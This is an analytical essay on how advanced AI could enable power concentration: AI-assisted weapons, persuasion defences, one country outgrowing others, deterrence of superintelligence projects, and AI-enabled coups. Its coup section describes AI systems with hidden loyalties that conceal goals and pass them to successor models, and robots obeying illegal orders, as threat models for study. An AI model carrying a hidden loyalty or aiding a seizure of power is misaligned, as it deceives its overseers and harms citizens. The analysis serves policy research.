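In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin sorts weapons by how soon AI might make them more dangerous. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come first because AI can help with them mostly through software and they could spread to many users. Autonomous drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research come next, followed by advanced nuclear, nanoscale and orbital weapons. Martin considers war the biggest threat overall and gives permanent worldwide dictatorship a low plausibility. Martin says these ratings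 come from intuition, and much of the evidence on AI and weapons is newer than the paper.

A blackmailer could try to control people by threatening to use such a weapon unless they obey. That might win a ransom or the release of prisoners, but it would be a poor way to govern. The victims would have to believe that the weapon exists and that the blackmailer would risk his or her own life to use it. They would also have to believe that obeying would keep them safe, or they might as well resist. Even if they believed all this, the blackmailer could not tell who was quietly disobeying. Meanwhile, the victims would be looking for the weapon and working on a defence.

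Accelerated research might produce a secret vaccine, which would make a biological threat more believable because the blackmailer's side could expect to survive. But protecting a whole country in secret would take factories and many helpers, so this kind of blackmail would suit a government better than a small group. A government that wanted to rule the survivors would still need police, surveillance or some other means of control.

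Nuclear weapons have similar limits. They help rulers deter an invasion but do not help the police decide whom to arrest. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an industrial explosion could make nuclear arsenals far larger, noting that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. Larger arsenals would make a war much worse, but they would not make any population easier to govern. AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence, though this would affect power between countries more than rulers' power over their own people.

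Molecular manufacturing is the hardest of these technologies to classify. It would build objects by guiding molecules precisely into place, as living cells do on a small scale. In principle it could produce medicines and computer chips as well as weapons. If it worked as its supporters hope, it could also replace many large factories, and a small group might be able to build a drone swarm that only a government could afford today. Whoever had it first could gain great power, but might find it difficult to keep the technology from others.

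### Citizens, journalists and defenders

The same tools can help people resist power. Amodei says drones have been key to Ukraine's defence, and Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which social media and other communication technologies helped protest movements. In the Minab case, commercial satellite images showed people outside the military that the school had been separate from the base for years. Journalists now use such images, which were once available almost only to governments, to check what officials tell them.

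Experimental evidence that defences work is strongest for persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short warning that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the AI's effect on opinions by about 48 percent (95 percent interval, 37 to 60 percent). It did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no clear further difference.

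Similarly, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade makes it less persuasive. The study used 60 British political issues and showed some participants the chatbot's exact instructions. People are also harder to persuade when they believe a chatbot is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. A propagandist would therefore do better to hide who controls the AI, so it would be useful for journalists to find out.

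Persuasive AI can also make politics less divided. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes chatbots that made people less polarised by contradicting their expectations of the other side. The researchers doubt that committed partisans would choose to talk with such a chatbot outside an experiment. Lack of attention also limits propaganda, but it may be a bigger problem for people trying to reduce polarisation, because a government can require people to use its products.

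These defences also depend on a fairly free society. A warning that halves the effect of propaganda is no help in a country where the government decides which warnings people see. Surveillance favours the state even more, because citizens can film a police officer but cannot search the state's cameras and files to learn what the police are planning.

Amodei argues that countermeasures to all these tools would require AI about as powerful as the attacker's. Rival governments might have such AI and hold one another back, but each could still repress its own people, who would not have it. The persuasion experiments are evidence against this claim in its broadest form, since a few sentences of text weakened the influence of advanced models and a small downloadable model matched a large one. His claim seems more accurate for drone swarms and mass surveillance, because an opposition movement cannot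 easily obtain the factories, camera networks and computing centres that a state can build.

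## How a lead in AI could become power over other countries

A government that uses AI to control its own citizens still has to deal with other governments, which have armies and may have advanced AI too. To dominate them, it would need AI that is months or years ahead of theirs, and it would have to turn that lead into a more useful advantage before they caught up. Writers on the subject often call the result a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to take over the world.

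### From months to years

If AI makes research ten times as fast, a nine-month lead equals 7.5 years of ordinary progress. The gap stays that large as long as both countries keep advancing at ten times the usual speed and the follower remains nine months behind.

If technology advanced ten times faster, a nine-month lead would amount to 7.5 years of progress at the normal pace, which can be long enough to develop a decisive weapon. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than seven years later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that at tenfold speed, only about 200 days would separate the discovery of fission from the first test of a bomb. A country nine months behind would not yet have discovered fission when the leader tested its weapon. But 7.5 years of progress often changes much less. The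 US Air Force, for example, still flies B-52 bombers that Boeing finished building in 1962.

The figure also overstates the advantage a leader could use, because the leader would still have to build the weapons. Factories would not speed up tenfold at first, and even the six to nine months that Denain and Rivière allow for a new robot factory in China could use up most of the lead. The leader might have designs that are years ahead while its army still fights with weapons its rivals understand. Meanwhile, rivals could steal the designs or hide their own forces. Software is the main exception, because a country can make copies of its new hacking tool as soon as it works. A lead would therefore probably matter first in cyberattacks.

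### When a lead grows

A lead doesn't necessarily grow. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both double every 30 years, the ratio will still be eight to one in a century.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if growth kept speeding up during an industrial explosion. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one and could widen its lead without attacking anyone. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

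A simple formula for such growth makes output proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a limit date at which output would become infinite. A follower on the same path one year later has a limit date of T + 1. The leader's economy is therefore larger by a factor of (T − t + 1)/(T − t), which rises as the limit approaches:

| Time until the leader's limit date | Leader's size relative to the follower | Time for the leader's output to double |
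|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.25x | 2 years |
| 1 year | 2x | 6 months |
| 3 months | 5x | about 6 weeks |

Output can't become infinite, so real growth would leave this path before T. Suppose growth settled at one doubling a year, roughly Binder's estimate for an industrial explosion using existing production methods. A one-year lead would then make the leader's economy twice as large as the follower's, and a six-month lead would make it about 1.4 times as large. If output doubled every four months, a one-year lead would make it eight times as large. So even a fairly long lead would make the leader's economy overwhelmingly larger only if growth became extremely fast.

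Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the countries producing the other three-quarters traded freely with each other, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks AI could bring the United States to that share. It says that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. That figure is about right if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, though a 25 percent share can't itself grow eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

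Even a country with more than half of world output would need things made elsewhere. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to work out how to build the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought considers a scenario in which a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level, and argues that very fast growth would soon make up the loss. If output doubled every year, though, recovery would still take about 19 months. A government might find it easier to reduce trade gradually, or to get better terms by threatening to end it.

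Copying is a more serious obstacle, because the leader has to invent each technology while followers can copy it, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart. Forethought expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. A German company might use an American AI to learn how to build robots in its existing factory, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making some of their most profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only by making a large and well-coordinated effort to stop such copying. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from a group of democracies seeking to exclude authoritarian countries, though a small group that had seized power might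 also try.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if the leader advances a hundred times as fast as normal, ideas will not spread a hundred times as fast to compensate. This is convincing for knowledge that travels through people, such as engineers who change jobs. It is less convincing for a stolen AI model, which can be sent abroad in hours and can then help its new owners understand everything else they have copied.

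Members of a dominant group would also have reason to distrust one another. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a group of countries together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

An economic lead might still be temporary, because other countries could catch up once the leader ran out of new technologies to discover. Forethought suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might take 90 percent of the solar system's resources and keep them after its technological lead ended. But other countries would expect this, and some could attack launch sites on Earth.

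Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, and finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. In its example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings and doubles them every month for nine months. It ends up with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If it doubled them once a year instead, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

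### Two historical precedents

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but it did not come to dominate the world. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and communists won most of China.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons brought less power than one might expect, partly because the United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, while the Soviet Union had a huge army near western Europe. Americans also wanted their soldiers home after a long war. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons, but President Truman did not adopt that policy. The monopoly also ended sooner than American intelligence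 expected, because Soviet scientists had help from spies and copied the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

Industrial technology helped European countries conquer most of Africa in the late nineteenth century. At the Battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and gunboats killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 soldiers. But the industrial countries did not always win. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and stayed independent.

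The industrial powers had advantages that the United States lacked in 1945. They had built up their lead over decades, they could produce weapons in large numbers, and the people they attacked could not strike back at London or Paris. AI might give the leading country some of the same advantages. Robot factories could make weapons quickly, and robot armies could occupy a country without relying on soldiers who tire and want to go home. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore a less reassuring precedent than it first seems.

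The length of the lead still matters. If AI speeds up technological progress tenfold, a country needs a four-year lead to open a 40-year gap in technology. Its government must also want to dominate other countries, and one like Truman's might choose not to use an advantage that a more ruthless government would exploit.

### Can AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

The countries most likely to resist an AI leader today can destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even with very advanced AI, the leader would struggle to take that ability away. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks to prevent remote hacking. More speculative methods, such as using tiny drones to block missile launchers with small explosions, would probably miss some launchers. Even an attack that disabled 98 percent of a 500-warhead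 arsenal would leave ten warheads. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real target without revealing its intentions.

AI might weaken deterrence in other ways. It could search sensor data for submarines and mobile launchers, or help design cheap interceptors to shoot down missiles that survive a first attack. Most of these methods need a lot of equipment, which would take time to build and be hard to hide. A worried rival could respond by building more missiles or planning to launch them at the first warning. That might preserve deterrence, but it would make an accidental war more likely.

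Even a decisive advantage might not make conquest worthwhile. Delaney points out that a country sure to win could still suffer significant losses. A country leading in AI that could defeat China might still lose a city or give up years of profitable trade.

Nuclear weapons protect a country much better against invasion than against a rival's faster economic growth. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war because a rival's economy had doubled again. If the rival kept growing, it could eventually afford defences against nuclear attack that are out of reach today, so deterrence might only delay its domination.

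### How far behind is China?

The most important lead today is the United States' lead over China. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Estimates from late 2026 are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months, and the technology writer Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to chips and find American models harder to copy.

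Epoch AI dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

Other reports describe a small gap in performance between Chinese and American AI. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave a difference of 2.7 percent in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. These figures measure performance rather than time, and a gap of a few percent can represent many months of work. The size of the gap also depends on the test. On an index by the company Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scored 47 in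 late November and the best American model 65, according to Tom's Hardware.

An average score can also hide a large gap in a skill that matters for security. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the Chinese model scored 32.2 percent, against 76.2 percent for the leading American models. The American models, which the institutes tested with their safeguards off, gained the most serious kind of control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. A lead of a few months can therefore determine whether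 an attack usually or rarely works, although the follower may reach the same level soon afterwards.

Chinese AI companies stay close behind American ones partly by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, because Chinese companies also benefit from published research, theft, and training data that becomes cheaper after a few months. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts the lead by about half.

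The leader can influence the size of its lead. If American companies stopped letting outsiders use their best models, the gap might grow from six and a half months to 13. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, that would widen the technological gap from about 5.4 years of ordinary progress to nearly 11. The companies have already begun to hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data collected by people who train their own models on its models' outputs by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects people to find ways around them. Chinese companies can also learn from the code that American models write, which customers need to see. Cutting off access completely would cost American companies much of their income.

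Theft could erase the lead much faster. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead is illusory in practice as long as China can steal models or research secrets. He thinks the American advantage in computing power is more dependable, and estimates it at nine to one. Wang estimates seven to one, perhaps because they count different chips. A country that steals a model still needs chips to run it, so on Parrack's figure the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if both had the same model.

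More computing power also speeds up research, though less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. With the exponent (λ) of 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use to allow for duplicated work, it would be about 2.6 times as fast. A speedup of either size would help the leader stay ahead, but would not be enough to give it the sort of military superiority the British had at Omdurman.

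Such comparisons may not reassure people who fear losing. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be to slow down safely, and no one had a clear answer. She argues that many of them mistake China's plans for achievements. They point to its electricity supply, for example, even though it lacks advanced chips. If no lead seems large enough, the leading country will keep trying to extend its lead, which could make its rivals more willing to attack.

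### Striking first

A country that expects to be helpless in a year has a reason to act now. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. Countries have also attacked technology programmes without starting a full war. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and a computer worm called Stuxnet, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, later damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

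In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country tried to dominate the world by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps covertly or through cyberattacks at first and eventually by bombing data centres. Countries would expect this response, so none would try.

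Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation arises naturally but has to be maintained. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, they want rivals to communicate, verify each other's activities, and build data centres in remote areas where an attack would not kill civilians.

Delaney divides the proposal into three claims and gives his own odds for each:

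- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Together these give about a 25 percent chance that the threat works. On the same numbers, there is about a 17 percent chance that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Not all of those cases would lead to war, since the United States might continue developing AI in underground data centres. But 17 percent is a very large chance of a direct attack with no agreement to stop the fighting.

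Deterrence could fail because nobody knows how far an AI project can go before another country responds. A project can add a few chips every week without ever taking an obviously threatening step, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter, and that a country could start with small cyberattacks to show how serious it is. But starting small still requires each side to read the other's intentions correctly while its computers are under attack.

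Rivals also have to be able to see each other's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that AI projects must be secure enough to keep out terrorists but not foreign governments. AI companies and their governments have good reasons to want better security than that. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over a race, warns that better security could make quiet sabotage impossible and leave countries with only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable.

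Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that they mistake self-defence for aggression, and that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them. The reply is reasonable about spying, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would still be dangerous. Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), suggest a more cautious policy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*. They want the United States to prepare to survive the arrival of advanced AI, whoever develops it first, with more resilient systems and better defences. They don't propose winning the race or slowing it down.

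A country that is behind in AI is less likely to attack the leader if it expects to catch up. Delaney lists China's confidence that it can follow quickly as a reason it might never resort to sabotage. Russia has more reason to consider sabotage because it has no other way to compete in AI. Copying and theft of the leader's technology may therefore make a preventive attack less likely, and a leader that stopped both would give its rivals more reason to strike. Amodei nonetheless wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, so that they have time to develop AI carefully.

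### Who threatens whom

Much of this literature is American and treats China as the main danger. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, warns that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules that govern it, though the company also has a commercial interest in holding Chinese companies back.

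Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

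To Beijing, the United States is the country that is ahead and restricting its rival's access to chips. Delaney expects China not to trust American promises to respect its sovereignty, because the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that challenged its interests. In public, Chinese leaders tend to describe the danger as exclusion. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on it. This position suits a country that is behind, so we can't infer from it how China would behave if it were ahead.

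Many other countries also worry about exclusion. In 2024, more than 140 of them co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the United Nations on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in the Egyptian journal *The Cairo Review*, criticises the idea that whoever first develops something like artificial general intelligence wins, and predicts that the race will produce many losers and no winners.

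Countries outside the race have the least protection if that idea turns out to be right. Most have neither nuclear weapons nor leading AI companies, and could not credibly threaten to sabotage an American or Chinese project. Some have leverage because they make something the leaders need, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines. Even a successful agreement between the United States and China to develop AI slowly together might leave both far ahead of everyone else.

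## How a small group could take and keep control of a country

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if rapid AI development let one country dominate all the others, a small group that seized power there could end up controlling the rest of the world as well. They think such a seizure could happen even in an established democracy, because AI might remove the need for human supporters that has always limited rulers and plotters.

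### Why rulers need other people

A dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers to guard the palace, collect taxes and keep the power stations running, and they can refuse. One person's refusal achieves little, because the ruler can punish or replace that person. Refusal works when many people do it together, so each has to guess what the others will do.

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, built his theory of coups around this guess. He studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven attempts in Ghana. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in such a game, each person has an incentive to do what others are doing. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022),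 Singh describes officers who feared a civil war and so backed the side that seemed to be winning, even though they preferred the other.

This helps explain how the stronger side can lose. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more force than their main opponent, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin. But according to Singh's account, summarised in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they called off their attack on parliament at the last moment.

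Orbach, a historian, thinks Singh underrates belief and public resistance. In Tokyo in 1936, rebel officers lost their remaining allies once the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* also describes a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, from Singh's own research, that collapsed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters. People may therefore refuse out of loyalty or principle as well as calculation.

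This check was recently tested in South Korea, a rich democracy. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which his opponents controlled. He ordered them to drag lawmakers out, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and within two and a half hours of the declaration the Assembly had voted to end martial law, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. The decree lasted about six hours. The Constitutional Court later said that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

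A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026), and he appealed. In September, five former commanders received between nine and 18 years for their roles, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). These senior officers had cooperated, so the check on Yoon came from lower-ranking people, who would have had to use force against a crowd. Robots that followed the same orders exactly might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

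Once in power, a ruler still needs supporters. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) calls the people whose support is essential the winning coalition. They are drawn from the selectorate, the larger group of everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader. A leader who needs only a few supporters can reward each of them lavishly. A supporter who defects to a rival risks losing these rewards, because the rival also needs only a few people from the selectorate and may choose others.

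In their model, a supporter of an established leader keeps these privileges for as long as the leader lives, and has a W/S chance of keeping them under anyone else. If h is the chance that the leader survives to the next period, loyalty improves the supporter's chance of staying in the coalition by:

h × (1 − W/S)

Suppose a healthy dictator needs 1,000 supporters out of a million candidates. Staying loyal then improves a supporter's chance of keeping a place in the ruling group by almost 100 percentage points. If the dictator has only an even chance of surviving, the advantage falls to about 50 points, and a rival can buy the supporter for much less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, who were both chronically ill and whose supporters let mass protests succeed.

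Depending on a few people is also dangerous for the ruler. Among leaders with the smallest coalitions, 46 percent lost power through irregular means such as coups and revolutions, compared with less than 1 percent of those with the largest. The danger is greatest in the first year, before the leader has replaced untrustworthy supporters.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith do not discuss AI, but their model suggests that a dictator who is replacing most of the coalition with machines can't credibly promise its officers and officials future rewards, just as a dying dictator can't. They would have good reason to defect while the dictator still needs them, unless they expected every rival to replace them too. The transition could therefore be the most dangerous time for the dictator and the last good opportunity for everyone else to resist.

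### How AI could replace human supporters

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. Forethought focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. For some kinds of coup, Forethought also assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most advanced AI capabilities.

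An AI workforce could become loyal to one leader openly. The head of state is often also the formal commander of the armed forces, and so can justify wanting military robots to obey orders. In one of Forethought's examples, a government under pressure from a foreign rival trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders, although nobody designed them for a coup.

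A better rule would be hard to write. During a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what is legal, and a robot would have to decide whom to believe. Robots trained to defer to the supreme court would help it take over if it baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature. Today, the army would probably ignore such a claim.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. It expects hiding a loyalty to become easier once AI does most AI research, because fewer people will see how each new model is made. One compromised model could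 then pass its loyalty on to its successors, including some the army later buys. Detection methods should improve too, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking.

Exclusive access means that one person or a small group can use capabilities that nobody else has. This could be dangerous even if the government and army had hardly begun to use AI. It also makes the other two risks worse. For example, a president with the only superhuman AI political adviser could ask it how to persuade the army to accept obedient robots.

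Machines could make a coup possible without replacing the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening. Singh's theory helps explain this, because most officers wait to see who will win. A modest robot force might therefore only have to look like the winner. Forethought also imagines officers who all rely on the same AI adviser, which tells them all at once that a coup has already succeeded. Turkey's experience suggests that plotters would struggle to silence every other source of news, but a few hours of confusion might be enough for the coup to succeed.

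### From exclusive access to control

Many people can now use frontier models. A developer's employees get them first, often with fewer safeguards, and the public gets a restricted version some months later. Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs, accelerating progress or a government takeover could reduce the number of leading projects. Inside each project, AI could replace the researchers who now need access, and security rules could keep the most dangerous capabilities from the remaining staff. Executives citing productivity, or a head of state citing national security, might exempt themselves from these rules.

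Faster technological progress would turn an ordinary delay in access into a large inequality. If technology advanced ten times as fast as normal, people who got access two months late would be 20 months of ordinary progress behind. Legislators might then be trying to supervise a project with tools that were, in effect, nearly two years out of date.

The group with access could also have an enormous workforce. Forethought calculates that by 2030 one AI project might run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. That would equal 5 to 50 billion workers, more than the world's human workforce. This assumes that AI will use computation as efficiently as the human brain does. Even a thousandth of the lower figure would be five million full-time advisers, programmers and engineers who answered to a handful of people.

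Forethought's scenarios for a head of government suggest a path with five steps:

1. The leader puts all frontier AI development under one agency, citing national security. Lawmakers could refuse to fund it or insist on supervising it, and the companies could go to court.
2. The leader demands private use of the strongest models, with no record of the requests. Staff could refuse or warn others, and the advantage would shrink if opposition parties had the same models.
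3. AI helps the leader win elections, find legal loopholes and choose opponents to prosecute. Voters, judges and journalists could still resist, especially with good AI of their own.
4. AI replaces officials who might object to illegal orders, including those who run elections. Officials could resign publicly or refuse to cooperate, and suppliers could refuse to provide AI that ignores the law.
5. The leader declares an emergency, perhaps after staging a cyberattack and blaming a foreign country, and dissolves the legislature. Soldiers and police could refuse to enforce this, provided they are still human.

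The first two steps might look like ordinary government, and a leader could take them without planning a coup. Forethought thinks many people would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose, so someone who seems trustworthy at the first step may behave differently at the fifth.

The third step seems the least certain. Forethought imagines a leader winning landslides with perfectly judged messages, but in election experiments so far, AI has usually moved opinions by only a few points, and rival parties could use it too. Forethought also acknowledges it is unclear how far AI will surpass people in politics. However, a leader might not need a landslide. Yoon's opponents controlled the legislature, and even a small, loyal majority might have kept it from voting against him.

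A leader could also use hacking to seize power with less political maneuvering. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a president uses exclusive hacking tools to disable some of the army's robots and take control of the rest. This would work only if the army had already automated heavily and many of its machines shared the same flaws. Buying robots from several independent suppliers would make such an attack harder.

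The head of an AI company would start with better AI but no army. In Forethought's scenario, the company automates its own research and then replaces its staff. Employees could stop the plan while the company still needed them, and a strong board could remove the chief executive. Outsiders might not know about the plan. When Forethought wrote in April 2025, companies did not have to publicly disclose what their internal models could do.

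The company then earns trillions of dollars and builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. Competition authorities, investors and electricity suppliers could all intervene. When the government tries to break the company up, the company's chief orders the factories to make tiny drones, which attack key officials and patrol the capital. To prevent this, inspectors would have had to check what the factories could make, as well as what they were making.

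A company could hardly hide trillions of dollars in sales and the factories needed to supply them, although Forethought calls this build-out rapid and secret. The company might hide its intentions and best weapon designs. Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest that robot production would also take years to scale up, even if demand surged. Small drones are easier to make, but a watchful government would probably have months to act.

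The government might still hesitate if it relied on the company for tax revenue or for defence against a foreign rival. Officials who expected the company to win might also decide not to enforce the law against it, just as officers avoid the losing side in a coup. But the company would have to take more visible steps than a head of government would, and it would still have to persuade or force the population to obey. A partnership between the two could be more dangerous than either alone, because the head of government has the authority and the army that the company lacks.

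### Who is most likely to try?

The main candidates for such power start with different advantages:

| Candidate | Already has | Still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Autocrat | Police, censorship and no fair elections to lose | Advanced AI, and continued support from generals and officials |
| Elected leader | Legal command of the army and influence over AI companies | A way past courts, lawmakers and voters |
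| Military officers | Weapons and trained troops | Troops who will take part, and usually access to the best AI |
| Head of an AI company | The best models and the experts who build them | Legal authority and armed force |

Amodei ranks those who might use AI to seize or entrench power by their access to AI, existing political power and any history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines all three, and AI companies last. Democracies normally have safeguards to keep governments from using the army and intelligence services against their own citizens, but Amodei thinks AI could get around them because it needs so few people to operate. He adds that some are already eroding.

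The order partly reflects Amodei's question. He was comparing the danger of AI-enabled tyranny in general, whereas Forethought asked who might stage a coup. The Communist Party already rules China, so it would use AI mainly to stay in power and perhaps to extend its power abroad. Forethought thinks the greatest risk of a coup comes from the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

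They disagree more seriously about companies. Amodei argues that companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would have to do to take power would be illegal or very suspicious. Yet he ranks them below countries that he says can run frontier models in their data centres but do not develop them. That order makes sense if AI advances slowly, because a government with a police force can do more with a slightly older model than a company can with the newest one. If AI research accelerates sharply, the newest models could be far better than anything available outside the companies that make them. Amodei expects this acceleration, which is a reason for him to rank companies higher.

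He calls it "somewhat awkward" to discuss this danger as the head of an AI company, and his ranking makes companies like his own look less urgent to control than several kinds of government. His interest is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. He could have left companies off the list, but he included them and wants the public to watch them carefully. He also suggests that they promise not to stockpile military hardware in private or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability.

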